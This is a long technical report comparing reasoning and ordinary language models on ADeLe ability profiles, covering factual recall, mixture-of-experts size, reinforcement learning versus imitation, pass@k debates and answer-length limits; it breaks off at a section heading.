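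Models may also reason about facts less well than they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that telling OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step improved its recall by slightly more than 1 point on two sets of factual questions, but did not help on mathematics problems. This may be because reasoning training concentrates on mathematics and code, which teach models to work through a problem but give them little practice at recalling facts.

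### Training a model to recall what it has stored

Reinforcement learning can improve recall even when the model writes no reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions immediately and rewarded only correct answers. They removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training questions, so the models couldn't improve by memorising the answers. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

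| Parameters | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 21.4% | 34.1% | 12.7 |
| 14B | 25.2% | 41.9% | 16.6 |
| 32B | 27.9% | 42.1% | 14.1 |
| 72B | 34.6% | 49.6% | 15.0 |

The same training improved both the 7B and 72B models, and the 72B model's lead grew slightly, from 13 points to 15. The 7B model after training almost matched the 72B model before training, so comparing only those two results would make a tenfold difference in size seem to hardly matter for knowledge.

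Most of the recovered facts were ones the models could already produce occasionally. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Of the questions a model had got wrong, training fixed about half of those whose correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 samples, but only 6% to 13% of those whose correct answer had never appeared. On SimpleQA, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters started at around 4% or 5% accuracy, and training changed this by less than 1 percentage point.

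Reasoning and reinforcement learning can therefore help considerably when a model has stored facts but has trouble recalling them. They help much less when a small model never stored the facts. This fits the small distilled Qwen models, whose knowledge lags behind their reasoning.

### Total and active parameters

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide parts of the network into separate blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The total parameter count includes all the experts, while the active count includes only the parameters that process a given token. Computation per token depends mostly on the active count.

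Knowledge seems to depend mostly on a model's total number of parameters, rather than the number it uses at a time. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 32 experts per layer that used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time. If only active parameters mattered, knowledge capacity per total parameter should have been about 11 times lower than in ordinary models. It was only 1.3 times lower after training on each fact 1,000 times, and 1.5 times lower after 100.

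Finished models show a similar pattern. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy on obscure facts, while active parameters explained 41%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Yang and colleagues tested, has 30 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion are active. Before reinforcement learning, it answered 31.4% of the Natural Questions correctly, more than the ordinary 32B model in the table. The comparison is rough because Qwen3-30B-A3B belongs to a newer generation, but a model limited by its active parameters would probably have scored much lower.

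The nine models behind ADeLe's size curves use every parameter for every token, so those curves don't have this problem. Anyone adding newer models would need to plot knowledge against total parameters, but total parameters may not be the right measure for reasoning. Mixture-of-experts models often perform worse than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that lack of storage is not the cause.

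### Looking facts up

With a search tool, a small model can answer questions about facts it hasn't stored, such as the year a museum opened. The model writes a query, the tool returns text from the web or a database, and the model reads that text before answering.

Gekhman and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how much search can help. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in its own reasoning. People reviewed a small sample of its verdicts and found almost all of them correct, excluding cases where it declined to judge. Without search or reasoning, the same model answered only about a fifth of the SimpleQA questions correctly. The two figures are not directly comparable, because checking a stated fact is easier than finding an unknown one, but search clearly gave the model access to facts it could not reliably recall.

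When a model can search, gaps in its knowledge may matter less. But it has to notice that it needs a fact, write a useful query and pick the relevant passage out of the results, so a weakness in identifying relevant information may matter more. A knowledge level measured without search could therefore greatly underestimate what the model can do with search.

Calderon and colleagues argue that models still need stored knowledge for speed, for fluent writing and for combining information from different contexts. Stored knowledge also helps a model decide what to look up. For example, a model that has never learned that two medicines interact may not search for an interaction when someone asks about the dose of one.

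## Which abilities are higher in reasoning models?

Reasoning models are better than ordinary models at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and working out what people believe or want. Zhou and colleagues found these differences in OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini and in the distilled Qwen models, and some of the gains appeared in models with as few as 7 billion parameters. Other abilities improve little or not at all. A model that solves nearly every problem in one reasoning test can still fail most problems in another.

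### Four scales with clear gains

The four scales cover quite different questions, as two examples from Zhou and colleagues show. The first is a logic puzzle in which every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D and every D is an E, and the solver has to say what this implies about A and E. They rate it at about level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for mind modelling. The second is the Sally-Anne task, which psychologists use with young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. They rate this task at about level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

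Gains in logic and mathematics are expected because developers concentrate reasoning training on these problems. A gain on questions like the Sally-Anne task is less expected. Zhou and colleagues point out that such questions usually require the model to distinguish what is true from what a character thinks is true. A chain of thought might help because the model can write down both where the marble is and where Sally last saw it.

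Reasoning models differ from ordinary models especially clearly in their characteristic curves for identifying relevant information and for mind modelling. Ordinary models generally level off near demand level 4. Reasoning models still answer a fair share of the questions at higher levels, and some of their curves suggest that they would also do so beyond level 5. Performance beyond level 5 is extrapolated, because ADeLe has no questions above that level and, at level 5, only 23 for identifying relevant information and 13 for mind modelling.

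Both gains appear even in the distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, whose overall accuracy is between those of LLaMA 11B and LLaMA 90B. But Zhou and colleagues did not profile the Qwen model that DeepSeek started from, so they have no comparison from before and after distillation.

A one-level gain in mind modelling also can't yet be translated into a comparison with people. When Romero and colleagues estimated how many people worldwide could answer questions at each level, their fitted line for mind modelling wrongly showed higher-level questions as easier for people. They think this is probably because they had so few examples at levels 3 and 4, so the estimate needs to be repeated with more questions.

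Accounts for general readers describe the gains more loosely. According to Microsoft, reasoning models are better at "interpreting user intent", and AlphaGalileo's press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* mentions "understanding what a user is actually asking". No ADeLe scale measures this ability directly. Both phrases probably refer to mind modelling, identifying relevant information, or both, but a model can work out where someone with a false belief will look for an object without being any better at guessing what a person meant by a vague request.

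### Learning and abstraction

The evidence is less clear for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction. In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues list learning and abstraction among the abilities that are higher in reasoning models, and Microsoft repeats this. But when Zhou and colleagues discuss the profiles, they name the four scales above but not this one.

Even a clear rise in abstraction would be difficult to interpret, because questions that require a lot of abstraction usually require a lot of logic or metacognition too. The demand levels for abstraction correlate with those for logic and metacognition at above 0.8, higher than for any other pairs of scales. Many questions therefore count towards several of these abilities. If a model solves more of them because its logic has improved, its measured level of abstraction will rise as well.

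The scales are still distinct in principle. A question could require inventing a new concept and applying it in one easy step, or following a long deduction from familiar rules. A test with many questions of both kinds could show whether reasoning models are better at abstraction itself, but ADeLe's questions come from existing benchmarks, where the two demands tend to increase together.

### Only one metacognition scale shows a clear gain

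The clear metacognitive gain in reasoning models is in identifying relevant information, so it would be too broad to say that metacognition as a whole is higher. Zhou and colleagues do not single out critical thinking processes, the monitoring of several lines of thought, as a difference between reasoning models and other models.

The curves for calibrating knowns and unknowns differ little between models, so reasoning models seem to have little advantage on questions that require recognising the limits of one's own knowledge.

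The calibration scale is also narrower than its name suggests. One of the rated questions asks about the force on a ball rolling around the inside of a cone, with ten possible answers. A model earns credit for choosing the right answer, regardless of how sure it was, so it could become much better at stating its confidence without any change in its ability level on this scale.

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) measured models' tendency to answer questions outside their knowledge. They gave models 359 short scenarios with three options each. In one, a journalist asks an economics analyst how a new biomedical technology will affect financial markets. The analyst can give a confident forecast, admit a lack of expertise and suggest a specialist, or talk about inflation instead.

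The researchers then estimated where each model falls on a scale from about −3 (a strong tendency to decline to answer) to +3 (a strong tendency to answer without the needed knowledge). The table pairs reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developer or model family. The models received no instruction to be cautious or bold.

| Ordinary model | Score | Reasoning model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
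| GPT-4o | −0.55 | o1 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.20 | Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 0.17 | Qwen3-4B Thinking | −0.71 |

The reasoning model is bolder than its counterpart in the first pair and more cautious in the other two. Three pairs are a small sample, but they show no consistent effect of reasoning training. These scores measure a tendency rather than an ability, since a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge may still answer.

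### Three models with almost the same accuracy

OpenAI's o1 answered 84.3% of the ADeLe questions correctly and GPT-4o 71.3%. With a lead that large, o1 would have higher levels of most abilities even if reasoning training had improved all of them equally. Comparing models with about the same accuracy makes it easier to see whether their profiles differ in shape.

The distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters answered 69.8% of the 16,108 questions correctly, almost exactly halfway between LLaMA 405B (68.3%) and GPT-4o (71.3%).

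The two models' total scores are so close that a model far ahead on some questions must be behind on others. If the 14B model scored 10 percentage points higher than LLaMA 405B on the 3,286 questions in the logical reasoning slices, it would be about 330 questions ahead there. Its overall lead is only 240 questions, so it would have to be about 90 behind on the rest of the test.

Zhou and colleagues describe profiles mostly by type of model. Applied to these three models, their descriptions give the following pattern.

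| Ability | Distilled Qwen 14B | LLaMA 405B and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Logical and quantitative reasoning | Higher | Lower |
| Identifying relevant information | Continues to succeed above level 4 | Level off near level 4 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Continues to succeed above level 4 | Level off near level 4 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | About level 3 to 4 | About level 3 to 4 |
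| Attention and scan | About level 3 to 4 | About level 3 to 4 |
| Knowledge | Lower | Higher |

The last row relies on a description of very large models, so it is more certain for LLaMA 405B, whose ability level in natural sciences is 4.3, than for GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. The three models also come from different developers and were trained on different text, so reasoning training may not explain every difference between them. But a higher overall level can't explain the pattern, because the 14B model is ahead of the other two in reasoning and behind them in knowledge.

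The real difference in reasoning may be larger than the profiles show. A question that demands level 5 in logic and level 4 in knowledge belongs to the level-5 slice for logic, because no other demand exceeds 5. If the 14B model fails it for lack of knowledge, the failure still lowers the model's measured level of logical reasoning. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* lists this as a weakness of the method. This problem matters most for models with uneven profiles, which small reasoning models seem to have.

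The demand ratings also explain the 14B model's results less well. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to predict from the ratings which questions it would get right. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of being answered correctly 88% of the time for GPT-4o and 87% for LLaMA 405B, but only 83% for the distilled 14B model. The three models have nearly the same overall accuracy, so that can't account for the difference. Something the 18 scales don't measure seems to affect the distilled model more, perhaps whether its long chain of thought happens to go wrong early.

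Small distilled models also lag in spatio-physical reasoning, an exception to the general improvement in reasoning. The evidence is limited, as it is for the effect of size on this ability. Nearly 90% of the questions in the spatial slices are at level 4 or 5, so ADeLe shows that these models struggle with hard spatial problems but does not show whether they struggle with simple ones.

### High on one reasoning test, low on another

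The distilled 14B model solves nearly all the grade-school math word problems in GSM8K. On OlymMATH, which contains olympiad-style math problems, it solves 61.8% of the easier half and 13.3% of the harder half. Whether someone concludes that the model can reason might therefore depend on how hard the test problems are.

To explain such contradictions, Zhou and colleagues rated more than a dozen tests that people have cited as evidence for or against reasoning in language models. The table shows some of their findings. "Reasoning demand" combines the scales for logical and quantitative reasoning.

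| Test | Contents | Reasoning demand | Other main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Elementary arithmetic problems, reworded to catch shortcuts | Mostly level 1 | Few |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Low | Few |
| MATH500 | Mathematics problems that need more than one formula | Mostly levels 2 and 3 | Knowledge of formal sciences |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert multiple-choice questions in science | Mostly level 3 | Knowledge, calibration |
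| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Varied tasks, many with long inputs | Mostly levels 3 and 4 | Volume, atypicality |
| OlymMATH, easier half | Olympiad-style problems | Mostly level 3, some level 4 | Knowledge of formal sciences |
| OlymMATH, harder half | Olympiad-style problems | More at level 4, a few at level 5 | Knowledge of formal sciences |
| USAMO 2025 | Six proofs from the USA Mathematical Olympiad | Levels 4 and 5 | Knowledge of formal sciences, volume, atypicality |

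A high score on GSM8K shows that a model can handle low levels of reasoning, but it is little evidence of whether the model can handle level 4, which much of the harder half of OlymMATH requires.

The 14B model's score drops so much between the two halves of OlymMATH partly because its ability is within the range of difficulty they cover. Its odds of solving a problem are about 1.6 to 1 in the easier half and 0.15 to 1 in the harder half, or about 10.5 times lower. If the odds fell by the same factor for other models, a much stronger model's score might go from 99% to 90%, and a much weaker model's from 5% to 0.5%. The 14B model's score falls by many more percentage points, even though the problems become harder by the same amount in all three cases.

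The advantage of reasoning models also depends on how hard the questions are. Reasoning models and ordinary models both succeed on very easy questions and fail on very hard ones. The advantage is largest on questions that are slightly too hard for ordinary models, so a developer could make it look large or small by choosing the test.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary models on puzzles that can be made arbitrarily large. The reasoning models did about as well as the ordinary ones on the smallest puzzles and better on somewhat larger ones, but failed as the puzzles grew further. Shojaee and colleagues took this failure as evidence that the models were not really reasoning.

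Zhou and colleagues argue that making a puzzle larger mainly increases its volume. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Five discs require 31 moves and ten require 1,023, but the rule for choosing the next move is the same. They rated the puzzles' reasoning demands at roughly levels 2 to 4, while volume and some other demands varied more widely.

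Whether this answers the criticism depends on what one means by reasoning. Someone can understand a puzzle and still make a mistake on move 700. But many practical uses of reasoning, such as checking a long contract or proof, require a model to apply simple rules hundreds of times without a mistake. For those uses, being unable to carry out that many steps reliably is as serious as being unable to follow the logic.

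Models can also seem to reason better or worse because the form of the answer has changed. RIMO, another set of olympiad problems, has one version that asks for a number and another that asks for a proof in several steps, which is marked only up to the first flawed step. Models do worse on the proofs, which the RIMO paper attributes to weaker mathematical reasoning. According to the ratings, the two versions require similar levels of reasoning, but the proofs require considerably more comprehension, metacognition and, above all, verbal expression.

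Zhou and colleagues conclude that high scores on GPQA Diamond mainly indicate expert knowledge and calibration, though developers often present them as evidence of reasoning. If the scores mainly reflected knowledge, they should depend mostly on model size. Yet Li found that scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month, while recall of obscure facts hardly changed. One explanation is that much graduate-level science is in widely used textbooks, so even fairly small models may have stored it and needed better reasoning to apply it. If so, the ability a question demands most may differ from the one that separates newer models from older ones.

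These explanations also came after other researchers had published the scores. They fit the results well, but a stricter test would be to rate a new set of problems and predict the 14B model's score from its profile before running it on them.

### Newer reasoning models

Most of this evidence comes from o1, o1-mini and four distilled models, and newer models have since surpassed all six. Microsoft says that GPT-5, like o1, made gains in logic, mathematics and interpreting user intent, which suggests that the pattern continued in a later generation. But Microsoft gives no profile or ability levels for GPT-5, so it is unclear how large the gains are or whether its knowledge also rose.

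The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has ability levels for six models beyond the original 15, none of them from Anthropic's Claude family. Its charts combine the 18 scales into ten groups, one of which contains the three metacognition scales. Each group's score is the harmonic mean of its scales, an average that gives more weight to low values.

Suppose an ordinary model has level 4 on all three metacognition scales, and a reasoning model has level 5.5 for identifying relevant information but still level 4 on the other two. The group score rises from 4 to 4.5. It would rise by as much if all three abilities had gone up by half a level, so the charts can't show whether the newer models have improved at calibration or only at identifying relevant information.

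Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested several newer models, but they measured tendencies such as risk aversion and introversion instead of ability levels. Two of these models, the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B, come from the same developer and have the same number of parameters. Their ability profiles would show the difference between a reasoning model and an ordinary one without the large size difference that complicates comparing the distilled 14B model with LLaMA 405B.

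## Does the gain come from reinforcement learning, imitation or longer answers?

Reinforcement learning and imitation both improve reasoning in controlled experiments. Reinforcement learning mainly makes a model succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally, while imitating a stronger model can also teach it solutions it would almost never produce on its own. Longer answers account for part of the gain. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and code, so it explains the gains in logical and quantitative reasoning better than those in mind modelling or in identifying relevant information.

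### What the profiles leave open

The distilled Qwen models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and had no reinforcement learning of their own. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for o1 but has not disclosed the model's size or the base model it was trained from, so some of o1's lead over GPT-4o may have existed before the reasoning training. Both kinds of reasoning model also write much longer answers than the ordinary models in the comparison.

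DeepSeek trained R1 with both imitation and reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, reports that DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek alternated imitation with reinforcement learning. One imitation stage used about 800,000 examples, which combined the model's own best reasoning with material that needed no reasoning. DeepSeek then trained the distilled Qwen models on the same examples, so they copied behavior that reinforcement learning had produced in another model.

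To separate the causes, a researcher would need three copies of the same model. One would get reinforcement learning, another would learn to imitate long solutions to the same problems, and the third would get no reasoning training. The researcher would then test all three under the same limit on answer length, first a short limit and then a long one. If the copy without reasoning training caught up under the long limit, answer length would explain the gain. If a trained copy stayed ahead even under the short limit, the training must have improved something else.

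*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's small distilled models did better than the same small models trained directly with reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore seems to work better for a small model when a much stronger teacher is available, but we can't tell from the final scores what each method changed.

### The same mathematics problems, three kinds of training

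Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) came closest to the ideal experiment in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with no instruction training, on the same set of mathematics problems. The first copy learned by reinforcement learning, with feedback only on whether its final answers were correct. The second learned to imitate correct solutions with long reasoning from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The third imitated correct solutions that Qwen3-32B had written with its reasoning mode switched off.

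The researchers then tested all the copies on 12 benchmarks. "Other reasoning" in the table covers graduate-level science, programming, planning and medical questions. "Other tasks" covers conversations about a passage, common sense about time, following instructions and recognising made-up claims.

| Training on mathematics problems | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
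| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation of short solutions | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Imitation of long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

These are averages of the individual benchmark scores. (The paper prints 60.0 as the reinforcement learning average for other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning and imitation of long reasoning improved performance in mathematics by similar amounts, but only reinforcement learning also improved performance on tasks that need little reasoning. Both models trained by imitation got much worse at these tasks. The model that imitated long reasoning fell from 35.7% to 2.3% on the test of made-up claims. A score that low probably means the model often answered in the wrong form, so the drop may overstate how much ability it lost.

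The gains in other reasoning depend heavily on the planning test, where the untrained model scored 10.7% and all three trained models scored between 65% and 70%. Even imitating short solutions had this effect, so the untrained model was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form. Without the planning test, imitating long mathematical reasoning hardly helps with other subjects, raising the average from 36.6% to 37.5%, while reinforcement learning on the same problems raises it to 46.2%.

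One likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and leaves much of its other behaviour unchanged, while imitation also makes it copy another model's style. Huan and colleagues compared each trained model's next-word probabilities with those of the original model and found much smaller changes after reinforcement learning than after imitation. On mathematics problems, the words whose probabilities changed most were logical connectives such as "But" and "So". Imitation also changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task.

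The same pattern appeared in more than 20 reasoning models from other developers, measured with an index that divides a model's relative gain in other areas by its relative gain in mathematics. The index can be misleading when the gain in mathematics is small. In the controlled experiment, for example, the model that imitated short solutions scored 741.5 for transfer to other reasoning, compared with 79.6 for the model trained with reinforcement learning, although it did worse on three of the four tests.

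These results seem to conflict with the profiles of the distilled Qwen models, which were trained by imitation yet improved in areas as far from mathematics as mind modelling. The training data may explain the difference, since Huan and colleagues used only mathematics, while DeepSeek's 800,000 examples covered many kinds of task. If so, the distilled models improved broadly because they imitated R1 on a wide range of tasks, and their profiles are weak evidence that practice in mathematical reasoning spreads to other abilities by itself.

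### New solutions or more frequent ones

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will usually fail it on a test that allows one answer. If training raises its success rate to 60%, it may have learned something new or just become better at using abilities it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

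If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, called pass@*k*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The invented numbers below show how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 60% | 0.01% | 30% | 51% |

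Training lowers the model's chance of solving problem B at least once in 256 attempts from 92% to 2.5%. A test that allowed only one attempt would show a large improvement but not this drop.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, but the models they started from overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B model without reinforcement learning was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during reinforcement learning, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

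With so many attempts, a model might reach some correct answers by luck. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, which a model solved less than 5% of the time. The untrained model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them, at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent but doesn't create them.

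Imitation had a different effect. They also tested the distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that Zhou and colleagues profiled. In mathematics, it scored well above its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however many attempts the models were allowed, while a model trained from the same start with reinforcement learning did not. The distilled model had learned solutions from R1 that its starting model would rarely or never have found. The ADeLe profiles lack such a before-and-after comparison, though this one covers only mathematics.

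The dispute doesn't affect whether the gains in the profiles are real. An ability level depends on how often a model succeeds on one attempt, so it rises when that rate goes from 10% to 60%, whatever the reason. The reason hardly matters to someone who asks a question once, but it matters more to someone who can generate hundreds of answers and check them automatically, for example by running a program's tests.

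### Replies to the pass@k argument

One reply is that the training was too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) notes that developers often stop after a few hundred training steps, which may leave a model too little time to find new ways of reasoning. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answers. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model called ProRL for much longer. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they hold that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its starting model even when both get many attempts at each problem.

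Another reply is that total pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, because it loses the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during reinforcement learning, but as training continued, the model became unable to solve a growing number of other problems. After training only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, the model had a higher pass@256 on difficult benchmarks than the starting model.

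This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can help a model solve more problems in practice. But 256 failures don't prove that a problem was impossible for a model, because a model with a success rate of one in a thousand has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

A new ability is also hard to distinguish from a more reliable one when a problem takes many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves individual steps that a model can already perform, which lets it solve long problems. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the whole solution in about 1% of attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, it will succeed in 36%. The model hasn't learned any new steps, but it can now solve a problem that it used to fail almost every time.

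*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* presents Yue's and Liu's findings as two cases of one rule: given enough attempts, the starting model overtakes the trained one if training reduced success on problems the starting model rarely solved, but not otherwise. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports this with experiments in which a training method that protected the model's ability to solve such problems did better, mostly because fewer of them became unsolvable for the model. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

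### Which problems a model loses

The loss also turns out to be small. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026; not the Yang who wrote *Beyond Reasoning*) re-examined the evidence with stricter statistics. Two pass@k curves can seem to cross by chance, because the estimates for neighbouring values of *k* come from the same answers. Four of the models that Yue and colleagues used appeared to fall behind their starting models between 25 and 74 attempts. Only one passed Yang's test for a real crossing, and it no longer passed once Yang corrected for the number of models tested.

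Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems, allowing up to 32,000 tokens per answer. All four had been trained with reinforcement learning, starting from the 1.5B or 7B distilled Qwen model.

| Starting model | After reinforcement learning | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | Lead over the starting model at 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | DeepScaleR | 60% | 68% | −2.0 points |
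| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | ProRL | 60% | 72% | −2.1 points |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | AceReason | 74% | 80% | +0.8 points |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | Skywork-OR1 | 74% | 78% | −0.1 points |

Reinforcement learning improved all four models on a single attempt, so the distilled models could still improve after imitating R1. But with many attempts, both 1.5B models did worse than their starting model, including ProRL, despite its longer training. The 7B models showed no clear loss.

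The losses came from a few problems. For DeepScaleR and for ProRL, the starting model solved 33 of the 1,060 problems at least once in 128 attempts that the trained model never solved. Without those 33, both trained models would have stayed ahead. Training could have very different effects on problems that had been equally hard before it. The starting model solved two problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

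On the lost problems, the trained models tended to repeat one wrong answer. One model worked out that certain regions overlap, which was key to the correct answer, 179/250, but then abandoned this reasoning and settled on 89/125. It gave that answer in 125 of 128 attempts. Yang also gave ProRL the beginnings of correct solutions to nine stubborn problems. Even when given the first 4,096 tokens, the model reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

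Finally, Yang trained four copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning, with slightly different settings, and a fifth by imitating reference solutions. DeepSeek made its smallest distilled Qwen from the same starting model. On 3,000 new problems, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy by about 23 points and imitation by 12. With 4,096 attempts per problem, the reinforcement learning models each solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the starting model, while the model trained by imitation solved 24 more.

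In this experiment, the better method therefore depended on the number of attempts. But a loss of 17 problems out of 3,000 is less than 0.6 percentage points, and it met Yang's strictest standard in only one of the four copies. The comparison also isn't perfectly even, because the imitating model learned from 1,405 problems with solutions, while the others could practise on 8,000.

### More reinforcement learning

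Reinforcement learning can bring large gains when it continues for long enough. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*. ProRL also gained more over the 1.5B distilled model than DeepScaleR did (11.4 points compared with 7.6), but the two differ in training data as well as length of training.

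Continuing a training run doesn't always help. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped suddenly when the developers extended one run. In other cases progress stalled. To get training going again, they reset it by making the current model the new point of reference and discarding the training algorithm's accumulated state. The choice of algorithm seems to matter less. Yue and colleagues tried six and found little difference in pass@1 or pass@256.

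All these measurements cover mathematics or programming. They don't show how fast other abilities grow with more reinforcement learning, or whether they grow at all. For example, R1-Zero's rise of 55 points in competition mathematics can't be used to predict how much a model's mind modelling would improve with more training.

### How much comes from longer answers

Length alone has some effect. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, the model still recalled more facts than it did with no reasoning. In mathematics, however, most of the benefit probably depends on what the model writes, because solving a long equation requires intermediate results that filler doesn't contain.

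Comparing Huan and colleagues' two imitation-trained models gives a rough idea of what long reasoning adds. Both learned from the same teacher and the same problems, but the one that imitated long reasoning scored 17.5 points higher in mathematics and only 1.2 points higher in other reasoning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because long solutions also contain things that short ones leave out, such as checks and second attempts.

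Limits on answer length can distort the comparison in either direction. On a set of 1,000 mathematics problems, DeepScaleR was 19.1 points more accurate than the distilled 1.5B model it started from when answers were limited to 8,000 tokens, but only 7.6 points more accurate when the limit was 32,000. More than half of the apparent gain in reasoning at the lower limit therefore came from the starting model running out of space. The starting model writes longer answers, and 31% of them were cut off at 8,000 tokens, compared with 12% of DeepScaleR's.

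On programming problems, the token limit could even reverse the result. DeepScaleR and ProRL both did better than their starting model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but worse with a limit of 2,000, because they then ran out of tokens more often than the starting model did. A measured gain from reasoning training therefore holds only for a particular token limit.

### Where extra reasoning helps less

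Sprague and colleagues concluded in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) that chain of thought helps mainly on mathematics and symbolic reasoning. Their study predates most reasoning models and examined models that were prompted to write out their reasoning. This limit may not apply to models trained to reason, but newer results suggest that the benefit still varies greatly between tasks.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four closely related ones, so researchers can measure whether a model is right every time instead of only once.

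The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and they solved the questions in every group on at least some attempts. When they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly on repeated attempts, their average fell to 85.8%. This stricter measure is nearly the opposite of pass@k, which counts a problem as solved after a single success. Training that only makes existing successes more frequent adds little to pass@k at large *k*, but could considerably raise scores on the stricter measure.

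Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Errors in perceiving images made up 73% of all wrong answers. The most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Many errors would be expected to involve images because 58% of the questions include them, but that alone doesn't explain why extra reasoning did so little to correct these errors.

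A plausible explanation is that reasoning can rework the information a model has, but can't supply details it misread in an image or facts it never stored. A model that mistakes the green letter on the neon sign for a blue one can list the colours in the right order and still be wrong. But ADeLe contains no images, so misreading them can't explain why the small distilled models did poorly on its spatial questions.

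Looking at an image again doesn't reliably solve the problem. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 tasks about scientific images and tools for inspecting the images and running code. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often per task as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, yet the two scored almost the same, 60% and 59%. Because they are different models, this comparison doesn't measure how more inspection would affect either one. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same images with several different limits on inspection.

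## Do the gains in metacognition and social reasoning hold up in direct tests?

Only some of the gains hold up in direct tests. Reasoning models are often better than ordinary models at stating how sure they are, but worse at declining questions that have no answer. They do better on some tests of social reasoning and worse on others, and o1's very large gain on one kind of social question comes with a large loss on the opposite kind. Picking out relevant information has had the least direct testing.

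### What a demand scale measures

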